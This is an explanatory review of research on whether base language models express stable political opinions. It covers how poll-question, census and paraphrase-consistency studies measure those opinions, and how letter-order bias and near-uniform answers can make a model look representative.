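# Do base language models hold stable opinions, and what shapes them?

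## What a base model is and what a stable opinion would be

A base language model is a neural network trained only to predict how a piece of text continues. Most of its training text comes from the public internet, and the people who wrote that text disagree about abortion, taxes, immigration and much else. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude begin as base models, which their makers then train further to answer questions as an assistant. Researchers usually examine the politics of the finished assistant, which is a separate question from whether the base model has anything like views of its own.

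The answer helps explain where an assistant's leanings come from, since later training starts from whatever the base model already contains. It also matters to social scientists who use language models as stand-ins for survey respondents. Most of the evidence comes from fairly small models whose makers publish the weights (the numbers that define the network), such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies do not release the base versions of their frontier models.

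### Predicting the next token

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, which Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) write as P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ) in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. During training, a program runs the network over trillions of tokens of real text and adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Nobody marks which statements are true or which side of an argument is right, so training favors truth and consistency only to the extent that they make text easier to predict.

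To produce text, the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. A paragraph takes a hundred or more such draws, and two runs from the same opening can differ from the first word.

The temperature setting controls how random each draw is. The software raises every probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so they add up to one. Suppose the next word is "support" with probability 60% and "oppose" with probability 40%. At T = 1 these probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5 they become 69% and 31%, and at T = 1.5 they become 57% and 43%. At T = 0, by convention, the software always takes the most likely token. A researcher who asks at temperature zero therefore gets "support" every time and never sees that "oppose" had a 40% probability.

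Raising the temperature does not fix a model whose answers lack human variety, because it only reshapes probabilities the model already has. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026), which ran nine tuned models at temperatures of 0, 0.2 and 0.7, therefore treats temperature as a sampling setting and not as a proxy for differences between people.

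### From base model to assistant

A base model given the question "What is the capital of France?" may continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", because the question could be part of a list of quiz questions. The example comes from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a textbook on how developers turn base models into assistants. Lambert also gave two large models the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and a treaty on plant varieties. Tülu 3, a tuned model, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

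The training that makes this difference is called post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model still learns to predict the next token, but on example conversations, and developers score only its predictions of the answers. In preference training, which follows, people or other models judge which of two answers is better, and developers adjust the weights to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a separate model to predict those judgements and then uses its scores as a reward, while direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from the pairs directly. Recent models also go through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, but this training has less to do with opinions.

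All of this takes place inside a fixed conversation format called the chat template. Special markers divide the text into messages and label each one with a role: "user" for the person, "assistant" for the model, and "system" for an optional opening message, the system prompt, that gives background or instructions. The system prompt might contain today's date or, in Lambert's example, an instruction to respond in the style of a pirate.

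People sometimes take "a model without a system prompt" to mean a base model, which is a mistake. A base model never has a system prompt, because it has no roles and no template to put one in. As QSTN's *Guide*, the manual of a tool for giving questionnaires to language models, puts it, the input to a base model "is just plain text". A user can type "You are a helpful assistant" at the top, but to a base model that is the first line of a document like any other. A tuned model with its system message left empty, on the other hand, still answers as the assistant it was trained to be, because post-training changed the weights themselves. Lambert's specimen of the Tülu format contains no system message at all, and in it the reply to "How are you doing?" is that the speaker is just a computer program without feelings. So an experimenter who leaves the system prompt blank and asks about gun control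 is measuring the assistant. (On the account of Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, that assistant is one character which post-training brings out from the many that a base model can produce.)

The distinction between the two kinds of model is less clear in practice than in definition. *Base LLMs refuse too* found that the base version of Gemma 2 9B mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense when given the chat template, while a small Qwen base model handled the format without trouble. A likely reason is that recent training text contains a good deal of chatbot dialogue, in which case recent base models have learned to continue an assistant's side of a conversation along with other kinds of text.

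### Two ways to put a question to a base model

Researchers cannot instruct a base model to state its view, so they have to write a text that would naturally continue with a statement of one.

One way to measure a base model's opinion is to give it a poll question with lettered options. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's American surveys, showed the model each question with its options, and recorded the probability it assigned to each letter as the next token. The prompt layout varies between studies. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), an experiment on a different subject, ends its prompt for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with "The answer is (", which makes a letter the likely next token.

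The letters' probabilities then need rescaling. Suppose the model gives 0.20 to A, 0.10 to B, 0.06 to C and 0.04 to D, with the other 0.60 spread over tokens that are not answers. Santurkar and colleagues ignore the 0.60 and divide each letter's probability by the letters' total, 0.40, which gives an answer distribution of 50%, 25%, 15% and 10%. (They handle refusals separately.) The method takes little compute and involves no random draws. However, it would give the same distribution if the letters shared only 0.4% of the probability, and the distribution would then describe answers that the model almost never gives. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) first put each of their base models through supervised fine-tuning, because that stage teaches a model to answer with an option number.

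The other way is to give the model the start of a sentence and let it continue. For *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) wrote 84 openings such as "Abortion access in America should be..." The model can then hedge, change the subject or argue at length, which it can't do when it answers with a letter. Grief-Albert and colleagues used a similar method. They gave base models an interview transcript to continue and gave tuned models a system instruction to play a survey participant, without listing answer options for either. They preferred free text because the probability of a letter depends on both the option's content and its place in the list.

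Free text has to be classified, however, and classification adds its own error. Grief-Albert and colleagues used another language model to sort the replies into Pew's categories, and it agreed with an expert at a Cohen's kappa of 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. An open sentence also contains more clues about who might be writing it than a neutral poll item does, which matters a great deal for a base model.

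### A mixture of authors

Someone who has worked out who wrote the first half of a letter to the editor can make a good guess at the second half. The same goes for a language model. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the hidden traits, values and style that persist across documents from one speaker, and notes that inferring them can make the speaker's text easier to predict. This suggests an idealised description of what a well-trained base model computes:

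p(answer | text) = Σ p(author | text) × p(answer | author, text), summed over all possible authors.

The formula weights each kind of author by how likely that author is to have written the text so far, then mixes their likely answers in those proportions. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) uses the same formula with "concept" in place of "author". *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) likewise models a document by first drawing a hidden context and then drawing words to suit it.

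Suppose the policy is an inheritance tax, which 60% of the people who wrote the training text support and 40% oppose. When they write about the tax, supporters endorse it 95% of the time and opponents 5%. With no other information, the model should assign an endorsement a probability of 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 59%.

If the prompt contains the phrase "death tax", and opponents use that phrase four times as often as supporters, the estimate of the author's views shifts. Bayes' rule multiplies each group's share by how readily the group uses the phrase, so 60 to 40 becomes 60 × 1 to 40 × 4, which is 60 to 160, or about 27% for and 73% against. The probability of an endorsement drops to about 30%. A second phrase of the same strength, if independent of the first, would reduce the supporters' share to about 9%. These shifts come entirely from new evidence about the author, since the model's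 weights stay the same throughout.

The 60% is a share of text, not of people, so someone who posts a thousand times counts for more in the training data than someone who posts once, and people who never write online do not count at all.

The formula averages probabilities, not positions, so a base model does not hold the average opinion of the internet. Suppose half the authors would answer a question with 1 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the other half with 5. The average position is 3, which nobody holds. The model would answer 1 about half the time, 5 about half the time, and 3 hardly ever, because each sample draws one view from the spread.

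Once the model draws a word, that word becomes part of the text it continues. If it draws "oppose", it is now continuing a document whose author opposes the tax, and the rest of the paragraph should stay on that side. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, demonstrated this with a toy encyclopedia. It had equal numbers of articles by A-type authors, who believed one set of propositions, B-type authors, who believed another, and O-type authors, who believed both sets even where they contradicted each other. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles without labeling them by author type. Of the articles that the network then generated, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author and 36% only with an O-type. Articles often contradicted one another, but each was about as internally consistent as an article by its type of author would be.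 A simple classifier could identify the author type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state halfway through an article.

Shanahan and colleagues illustrate the same point with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot supposedly thinks of an object, answers the player's questions about it, and finally names it. If the player regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that is equally consistent with all the earlier answers, because the object isn't determined until the final reply is sampled.

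Real models don't fit the formula exactly, as Andreas acknowledges. One of that paper's samples has a narrator who never ate grilled cheese before their mother died but whose mother always made it for them as a child, a contradiction no coherent author would write. The mixture account is best read as a rough prediction about how base models behave, which experiments can check.

### What would count as a stable opinion

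An expressed opinion is the position that a model's output takes on a contested question, whether or not the model believes anything. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, similarly define a model's ideology as a pattern of expressed positions. They follow political scientists, who infer a legislator's ideology from recorded votes without access to the legislator's mind.

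Several of these researchers doubt that a base model has opinions of its own. Santurkar and colleagues treat "LM opinions" as shorthand for the opinions of the people involved in making the model. Andreas argues that a model trained on authors with incompatible beliefs should not, as a whole, encode a belief about the disputed proposition. Shanahan and colleagues write that there is "no such thing as the true authentic voice of the base LLM". But a model without a voice of its own can still have regular patterns in its output, and experiments can show whether it does.

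An expressed opinion is stable if it stays the same when something that shouldn't matter changes. There are at least five kinds of change to consider, and an opinion can be stable under some but not others.

The simplest test is to sample the same prompt again. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026), a study of moral judgements in several languages, counts a repeat only if the question form, the answer instruction and the order of the options are all identical. The mixture account predicts that base models will fail this test wherever authors disagree. With a 60/40 split between two answers, two samples match only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). The split itself could still be steady, so whether single answers repeat and whether the answer distribution does are separate questions.

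Changing the order of the options tests for order bias, such as a tendency to pick whichever option is next to the letter A. At temperature zero, a model with this bias would give the same letter every time the question was repeated, even though its answer did not reflect a view about the policy.

Rewording the question tests paraphrase consistency, but the test is fair only if the new wording doesn't hint at a different author. "Inheritance tax" and "death tax" can refer to the same tax, but the terms suggest different authors, so a good predictor should take the wording into account.

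Another test is issue coherence, which political scientists call constraint: how well a view on one issue predicts views on others. For example, someone who knows a committed conservative's view on taxes can guess that person's view on guns. A model can give repeatable answers without this coherence. Aldahoul and colleagues questioned 43 models at temperature zero and found near-perfect agreement between repeated runs, with a median Fleiss' kappa above 0.95. Shuffling the answers made little difference except to the smallest model. Yet a single model could be to the left of committed Democrats on one topic and to the right of committed Republicans on another. A base model may also be coherent within one generated document but not between two, as in the toy encyclopedia.

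The last factor is the text that precedes the question. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that rewording a question produced a significant shift in 10% of tests, while changing the context in which a model is deployed did so in 37%. A model that looks stable when questions are reworded can therefore still give quite different answers in a different context. Aldahoul and colleagues go further and describe a model as a "family of conditional response distributions", one for each role and set of instructions, with no single ideology behind them.

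A base model's answers should depend more on the surrounding text than a tuned model's, since that text is its only indication of who is speaking. If it gave the same answer after a union newsletter as after a sermon, it would predict text less well, and training discourages that.

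## Poll and census questions put to base models

A poll question with no text before it gives a base model almost no information about who is answering, so any default views the model has should show up in its answers. Santurkar and colleagues ran the first large test of this kind and concluded that base models best match the views of moderates, people on lower incomes, and Protestants and Catholics. That conclusion is now in serious doubt, because a model that ignored the questions would get much the same scores.

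### OpinionQA

Santurkar and colleagues built the OpinionQA dataset from 15 polls that the Pew Research Center ran between 2017 and 2021. Its 1,498 questions cover topics including guns, gender, driverless cars, food science and economic inequality. Each poll had about 2,500 to 10,000 respondents, and Pew publishes each person's answers along with details such as age, income, religion and party. The researchers could therefore calculate how Americans overall and each of 60 groups within the population answered every question.

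The study put the questions to nine models. Four were base models, ada and davinci from OpenAI and j1-grande and j1-jumbo from AI21 Labs. They ranged in size from ada, with 350 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), to j1-jumbo, with 178 billion. The other five were tuned models from the same two companies. The prompt listed the answer options in Pew's order and did not describe a respondent.

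The researchers rescaled the letters' probabilities into an answer distribution, leaving out Pew's last option, "Refused". On average, every model assigned at least 30% of its probability to the letters, so the distributions describe answers the models would give fairly often.

They then needed a way to compare a model's distribution with a human one. Most poll options form a scale, such as "a great deal", "a fair amount", "not too much" and "not at all". If everyone picks "a great deal", a model that picks "a fair amount" is nearly right and one that picks "not at all" is as wrong as it can be. The Wasserstein distance captures this. It is the smallest amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other, counting each move by the number of places along the scale. For N options it has a simple formula:

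W = Σ |H(i) − M(i)|, summed over i = 1 to N − 1,

where H(i) is the share of people who chose option i or an earlier one, and M(i) is the same share for the model. The largest possible distance is N − 1, when all the people are at one end and the model is at the other. The score for a question is

score = 1 − W / (N − 1),

which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for opposite extremes. A model's score for a group is the average over all the questions.

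In the paper's comparisons, each of the 60 groups was closer in opinion to the American public as a whole than any of the models was. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change.

The base models nevertheless scored higher than OpenAI's tuned ones. Against moderates, davinci scored 0.792 and text-davinci-003, the newest tuned model in the test, scored 0.705. OpenAI built text-davinci-003 on a different base, so the gap may not be due to tuning alone. OpenAI's tuned models also matched different groups best than the base models did, and were closest to liberals, high earners and people with degrees. AI21's tuned model still looked much like a base model.

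Santurkar and colleagues suggest that the base models resemble each other because they all learned from similar snapshots of the internet. They also point out that the groups closest to OpenAI's tuned models resemble the workers OpenAI reported hiring to rate answers, who were mostly young and college-educated. Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* (2023), an article for general readers, described models trained only on the internet as leaning towards less educated, lower-income or conservative points of view. "Conservative" doesn't describe davinci well, since it scored 0.773 with conservatives and 0.774 with liberals.

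Text-davinci-003 also answered with far more certainty than any group of people. It typically assigned over 99% of the probability to one option. Its approval rating for Joe Biden was over 99%, a level of agreement not found even among Democrats.

### The census test

Order bias could distort all of these scores. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) looked for it by putting 25 factual questions from the Census Bureau's 2019 American Community Survey to 43 models with 110 million to 175 billion parameters. The questions cover topics such as sex, age, health insurance, employment and income.

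Census questions make a good control because the true distribution of answers is known and varies widely from question to question. Americans divide almost evenly between male and female, but nearly everyone answers "no" to having given birth in the past 12 months. A model that reflected the population at all should split its answers about evenly on the first question and heavily favor "no" on the second.

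The researchers measured evenness with normalized entropy, which is 1 when every option is equally likely and 0 when a single option has all the probability. A yes/no question that splits 50/50 has an entropy of 1, and one that splits 95/5 has an entropy of 0.29. The entropy of the census answers varied widely from question to question, but each base model's entropy hardly varied. Larger models gave more even answers, whatever the question.

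The explanation turned out to be a preference for the letter A. To measure it, the researchers asked each question with its answers in every possible order, so that each answer took its turn next to A. A model that chose by content would then pick A one time in k, where k is the number of options. The A-bias is the amount by which a model departs from that:

A-bias = (average probability of "A" over all orders) − 1/k.

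All the models had a substantial A-bias, tuned ones included, and it was especially strong in models with a few billion parameters or fewer.

"A" normally labels the first option, so this could have been a preference for whatever comes first. In a further experiment on five families of base models, the researchers shuffled the letters too, so that A might label the last answer. The letter generally mattered more than the position. They guessed that small models favor "A" because it so often begins an English sentence, so they relabeled option B as "I", which begins sentences even more often. The small models then preferred "I". With labels such as R, S, N and L, the letters mattered somewhat less and position considerably more.

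The order of options also affects human respondents, who tend to favor those near the top of the list in written surveys. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) used altered Pew questions to test whether nine models, including three sizes of base Llama 2, share five such biases. No model followed the human pattern on all five, so a model's order bias is not a sign that it answers polls the way people do.

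Averaging over the orders of the answer options removes a model's bias towards a letter but keeps any lean towards an answer. Suppose a question offers "support" and "oppose", and a model gives A 80% of the probability whatever A stands for. It appears 80% in favor when "support" comes first and 20% in favor when "support" comes second, which averages to 50%. A model that favors A but also leans towards support might give "support" 85% when it comes first and 35% when it comes second, which averages to 60%.

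After Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged over the orders of the answer options, the base models showed almost no preference among the options. The normalized entropy of their answers was close to 1 on every question and at every model size, including for GPT-3 and Llama 3. The answers were far closer to a uniform distribution (equal probability for every option) than to the census figures for the country or for any state.

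The researchers repeated the test on the publicly available models with eight other prompt styles, including an interview format and questions in the second person, and got very similar results. They also had models fill in whole questionnaires, with each model's earlier answers summarized in the prompt. A simple classifier could tell these synthetic respondents from real census records more than 90% of the time.

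Tuned models gave less uniform answers, but these were not generally closer to the census data. GPT-4 came closest, but its answers were nearer to the census than to a uniform distribution on only 6 of the 25 questions.

### How a model with no opinion can look representative

Suppose 40% of people choose the first option on a four-option scale, 30% the second, 20% the third and 10% the fourth. The running totals after the first three options are 40%, 70% and 90%.

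A model that answers uniformly gives each option 25%, so its running totals are 25%, 50% and 75%. The differences from the human totals are 0.15, 0.20 and 0.15, which add up to a distance of 0.5. Dividing that by 3 and subtracting the result from 1 gives a score of 0.83.

A model with the opposite opinion would answer 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Its running totals are 10%, 30% and 60%, which differ from the public's by 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The distance is therefore 1.0 and the score is 0.67. On this question, a model with the reverse of the public's view scores only 0.16 lower than a model with no view, so a score of around 0.8 is very weak evidence of agreement.

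A third model puts all its probability on the first option, which is the most popular answer. Its running totals are 100% throughout, the differences are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the distance is again 1.0. It scores 0.67, the same as the model whose distribution is the reverse of the public's. Text-davinci-003 answers much like this third model, with 99% on one option, so its low scores reflect its certainty as well as any difference in its views.

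By the same arithmetic, a uniform model seems to match a group better when the group's answers are more evenly divided. If a second group answers the question 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%, the uniform model scores 0.70 with it and 0.83 with the first group. The first group's score is higher because its members are more divided, so the difference isn't evidence that the model learned from that group's writing.

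Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern when they reran the OpinionQA questions on the publicly available models. The more evenly a group's answers were spread across the options, the better a model scored at matching that group. Moderates, people on low incomes, Protestants and Catholics give the answers closest to uniform, and Santurkar and colleagues had found that base models match these groups best. People over 65 give the least even answers of any age group, and widowed people give the least even answers of any marital status. Santurkar and colleagues' 2023 paper had listed both among the groups that all the models represent poorly.

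The refusal rate also fits this explanation. Only 1.5% of Pew's answers were refusals, but the four base models gave "Refused" between 13% and 21% of their total probability across the options. A model that spread its probability evenly over four answers and "Refused" would give it 20%. It seems more likely that the models choose among letters without regard to content than that they are ten times as reluctant as people to answer poll questions.

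A second comparison is with the score that uniform answers would earn. Grief-Albert and colleagues calculated the distance between a uniform distribution and the public's answers to 59 four-option Pew questions about economic matters. It averaged 0.547, which is equivalent to a score of 0.82 on OpinionQA's scale. The four base models of 2023 scored between 0.79 and 0.82 with moderates, the ideological group they matched best. The comparison is rough because the two sets of questions differ, but it gives no sign that the base models did better than uniform answers would have. The scores of ada, by far the smallest of the four, are consistent with this. It scored highest of all nine models with every ideological and income group, yet a model that small is unlikely to be the best informed about American opinion.

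### OpinionQA's own check on order

Santurkar and colleagues knew that the order of the options could matter, so they repeated the whole analysis with the options shuffled, using the same random order for all the models on each question. This is a weaker check than averaging over different orders, since the bias towards a letter still distorts each answer. But over 1,498 questions the letter A falls next to every kind of answer, so the bias should no longer favour one group over another.

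| Group | davinci, Pew's order | davinci, shuffled | text-davinci-003, Pew's order | text-davinci-003, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.792 | 0.661 | 0.639 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.791 | 0.683 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.800 | 0.705 | 0.687 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.782 | 0.721 | 0.708 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.777 | 0.711 | 0.703 |

The paper reports that the trends stayed largely the same, and takes this as evidence that its results are robust. For the base models this is weak evidence, because a model that answers uniformly would also pass the check, since shuffling equal probabilities doesn't change them.

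In Pew's order, the four base models' scores with moderates ran from 0.792 to 0.822. In shuffled order they ran only from 0.800 to 0.811, although the largest model is about 500 times the size of the smallest. The ideological groups also ranked in the same order for all four models: moderates first, then the very conservative, conservatives, liberals and the very liberal. Similar training text could explain this agreement, as Santurkar and colleagues proposed, but near-uniform answers explain it without any assumption about the text. So the poll scores are not good evidence that base models share the views of moderates or of people on low incomes, or that they don't.

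The result for text-davinci-003 is more robust. After the shuffle, the model was still closer to liberals (0.708) than to moderates (0.687) or the very conservative (0.639), and the gap between liberals and the very conservative had grown slightly, from 0.060 to 0.069. Uniform answers could not produce this ranking, since they would favor moderates. An unlucky draw of random orders is also an unlikely cause, because the base models were given the same orders and scored lower with liberals than with conservatives. Text-davinci-003 also remained closer to more educated people, scoring 0.703 with postgraduates and 0.664 with people who had not finished high school.

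Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggested that the shift towards liberal, educated and wealthy groups could also be an artifact of order and letter bias, but they left OpenAI's models out of their rerun of the Pew questions because of cost, so they never tested the suggestion on the models that had shown the shift. OpinionQA's own shuffle is more direct evidence, and it favors a real difference. Not all post-training moves a model in that direction, though. AI21's tuned model, in shuffled order, scored 0.793 with conservatives and 0.776 with liberals, much like the base models.

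### Larger and newer base models

Even the large models among the 43 in the census test, such as GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, failed to connect the letters to the answers. The base models in OpinionQA are also old, and better ones might make this connection. Later studies find some progress, though less than models' improvement in other abilities might suggest.

*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) used 500 of the more contentious OpinionQA questions. The prompts named a group, such as people who live in the South, which made the task easier than answering with no context. Uniform answers, spread evenly across the options, were an average distance of 0.178 from the groups' real answers. Llama 2 7B's answers were 0.173 away, Mistral 7B's 0.153 and Llama 3 70B's 0.138. A fresh sample of real respondents would be about 0.031 away, since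 people within a group vary. Llama 2 7B therefore closed 3% of the gap between uniform answers and a fresh human sample, and Llama 3 70B closed 27%.

This progress depended on the prompt. The figures above come from a format that names the group in an earlier question and answer. When the prompt instead told the model to answer as if it belonged to the group, Llama 3 70B scored 0.209, worse than uniform. Llama 2 7B did not appear to use the group labels. People with similar levels of education tend to give similar answers, but the model's answers showed no such pattern across education levels.

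Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, tested a wider range of behavior. They combined 20 datasets, including opinion polls, moral dilemmas, economic games and personality questionnaires, and scored 45 models on how well they predicted the distribution of people's answers. The score compares a model's error with the error of a uniform answer:

score = 100 × (1 − model's error / uniform answer's error).

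A score of 0 means the model did no better than predicting an equal share for every answer, and 100 means a perfect match. For base models, the researchers used the probabilities of the answer letters, as in OpinionQA. The best base model, OLMo 2 32B, scored 15.9. Qwen2.5 72B scored 13.3, and the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored −0.65, slightly worse than uniform. Scores rose with size within most model families. The claim that base models of every size answer uniformly is therefore too strong for the newer ones, but even the best of them removed only about a sixth of the error of a uniform prediction.

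All these results come from the probabilities that base models give to answer letters, so they don't settle whether the models have no leanings or whether letters are a bad way to find them. The census test gives a reason to suspect the letters. When a base model gives even odds on whether a person has given birth in the past year, those odds don't reflect what its training text implies about births. Even odds on a question about gun control therefore can't show that the model has no leaning on gun control. A likely cause is that lists of lettered options come mostly from quizzes and exams, where any letter could be the right one. A model that can't tell which answer fits would predict such text best by spreading its probability over the letters.

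Grief-Albert and colleagues' free-text experiment avoids this problem because the base models never saw the options. Each model continued an interview 100 times for each of the 59 questions, and about 80% of the replies fitted one of Pew's categories. When no group was named, the distance from the public's answers was 0.398 for Qwen3 14B, 0.386 for Olmo 3 7B and 0.389 for Olmo 3 32B, compared with 0.547 for a uniform distribution. On OpinionQA's scale, where higher means closer, all three models score about 0.87 and a uniform distribution scores about 0.82.

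The improvement almost disappears when measured by total variation distance, which is the share of probability on the wrong options, regardless of how far they are from the right ones. Uniform answers scored 0.251, and the three models scored 0.237, 0.236 and 0.253, where lower is better. The models put their probability in roughly the right region of the scale without matching the actual percentages. Some of the improvement could even come from models giving mostly mild replies, which cluster in the middle of the scale and so are never very far from the public's answers.

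When the interview first established who was speaking, the base models' replies partly reproduced real differences between groups. Across six groups, such as Democrats, Protestants and the very conservative, the pairs of groups that differed most in real life also tended to differ most in the replies, with rank correlations between 0.61 and 0.75. The differences in the replies were about 70% as large as the real ones. Caution can't account for these results, so the models had learned something about who believes what, and it affected what they wrote.

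The base models could also express some of that knowledge as percentages. When a prompt began "The following is the estimated distribution of" and ended just before the first percentage, all three completed it with figures closer to the public's answers than a uniform distribution was. Qwen3 14B came closest, with a total variation distance of 0.194. But when Grief-Albert and colleagues measured the same model by the probabilities of its answer letters, its error was close to that of a uniform distribution, possibly because of a bias towards certain positions in the list.

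## Asking the same question again in other words and formats

If a model's answers don't depend on the question, rewording the question won't change them. The near-uniform answers that base models give to lettered questions could therefore be mistaken for very stable opinions. This makes it harder to interpret the results of a large 2024 test in which base models were more consistent than tuned ones, and one base model was more consistent than people.

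### Rewordings and related questions

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, tested models on more than 8,000 questions GPT-4 had written on over 300 topics. They compared the models with people on controversial American topics, such as abortion and euthanasia. Each topic had four or five questions, and each question came in about five wordings. For example, "Do you think abortion should be legally allowed?" was also asked as "Do you support the legality of abortion?" The researchers read all the English rewordings and removed three that changed the meaning.

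The researchers counted each answer as supporting or opposing the topic. For example, "yes" to legalizing euthanasia supports it, while "yes" to a question about whether people could misuse it opposes it. They shuffled the order of the answers and recorded the probabilities of the answer letters. They also gave the base models one worked example, the question "Is this a question?" with the answer "yes".

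To compare two answer distributions P and Q, they used the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M),

where M is the average of P and Q, and KL(P, M) is the sum of P × log(P/M) over the possible answers. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. For a whole set of distributions, the researchers found the central one that is closest to the others on average. The inconsistency score is the average distance from that center. Paraphrase inconsistency compares wordings of one question, and topic inconsistency compares different questions on one topic.

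A model that is certain of "support" half the time and certain of "oppose" the other half scores about 0.46, the maximum when there are two answers. (That figure fits the square root of the divergence with natural logarithms, so the worked examples below use the square root.)

| Topic inconsistency | Mean | Most consistent topic | Least consistent topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
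| Llama 3 70B, tuned | 0.19 | 0 | 0.45 |
| People (84 participants) | 0.29 | 0 | 0.44 |

The base model's scores also varied less between topics. It scored about 0.1 on women's rights and about 0.2 on euthanasia, while the tuned model scored 0 and about 0.4. The Llama 2 and Yi base models were also more consistent than their tuned versions, both across related questions and across rewordings. But the tuned version of Llama 3 was more consistent across rewordings than its base model.

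An undecided model can get a perfect score on this measure. If it gives each answer a 50% probability every time, its distributions are identical and its inconsistency is zero. Moore and colleagues used probabilities partly to separate such a model from one that is certain of opposite answers on different occasions. The score separates those two, but it doesn't separate an undecided model from one that holds the same firm view every time.

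Models and people are also hard to compare on this scale. A model would score 0.12, Llama 3 base's average, if it gave "support" a 67% probability on half of the questions and 33% on the other half, which would put it on opposite sides of the issue. The human participants could answer only yes or no, so any change counted as a complete reversal. A person who answered four questions out of five in support would score about 0.27, close to the human average. The base model's lower score therefore doesn't mean that it took the same side more often than people did. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that they probably overestimated human inconsistency, and the gap shrank when they used a measure based only on each model's top answer.

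Some of the differences between topics may come from how GPT-4 wrote the questions. On women's rights, "yes" means support in all four questions. On euthanasia, it means support in three questions and opposition in the two about misuse and a slippery slope. A respondent who said yes to everything would score 0 on women's rights and near the maximum on euthanasia, much as tuned Llama 3 did. Someone who favors legal euthanasia but thinks people could misuse it would also score near the maximum on euthanasia, even though those views are compatible. A tendency to say yes can't fully explain the results, because sex education was also among the most consistent topics, and "yes" means support in some of its questions and opposition in others.

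The measure shows that the answer distributions of large base models change little when the question changes, but it doesn't show whether this is because the models have steady leanings or because the question has little effect on their answers.

An experiment with Swiss politicians gives reason to suspect the second explanation. Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, gave models 60 questions from an election questionnaire along with one member of parliament's answers. The models then had to predict that member's yes-or-no answer to a statement about values. The researchers repeated this for seven statements and 192 members. The base version of OLMo 7B answered "no" all 1,222 times, which is perfect consistency and obviously not an opinion. (It did not always answer "no" when the prompt contained fewer examples.)

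The base version of Llama 3.1 70B gave "yes" an average probability of 55%, with a standard deviation of only 9 percentage points across all members and statements. The tuned version averaged 50% with a standard deviation of 41 points, because it was usually close to certain one way or the other. The tuned version predicted 84% of the answers correctly, while the base version predicted 55%, less than the 62% it would have got by always choosing the majority answer. The base version's small shifts in probability still carried some information, since it was right 82% of the time on redistribution and 77% on the environment, where the majority answer was right only 52% of the time.

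### Replies to politicians' posts

In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) used material closer to ordinary political argument. They collected 4,600 posts from X by about 200 politicians in 23 countries and translated them into English where necessary. For each post, they used five multiple-choice prompts to ask whether the model was aligned with the post's viewpoint, favored it, found it compatible, agreed with it or supported it. The options amounted to support, oppose, neutral and not sure.

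The researchers compared three base models with their tuned versions, first on all the answers and then without the "neutral" and "not sure" ones.

| Model | Agreement between prompts, all answers (base → tuned) | Agreement without neutral and not sure (base → tuned) | Neutral answers (base → tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.9% → 61.7% | 70.1% → 73.9% | 0% → 11.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 60.8% → 49.5% | 67.8% → 68.2% | 3.1% → 22.1% |
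| Qwen2.5 14B | 56.5% → 54.2% | 63.0% → 70.3% | 5.1% → 16.2% |

Gemma looks much less consistent after post-training when all answers are counted. The difference disappears when neutral and unsure answers are excluded, so the tuned model was mostly switching between taking a side and declining to take one. With the same exclusion, Qwen's tuned version goes from slightly less consistent than its base to clearly more consistent. Osman and colleagues suggest that the rise in neutral answers reflects developers' efforts to make their models more politically neutral.

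Base models show less of an advantage in these results than in Moore and colleagues' study. One likely reason is that Osman and colleagues recorded a single answer at temperature zero, while Moore and colleagues recorded probabilities. If a new wording moves a base model from 51% support to 49%, its probabilities barely change but its recorded answer reverses. The studies also used different models and questions, which may also explain the difference.

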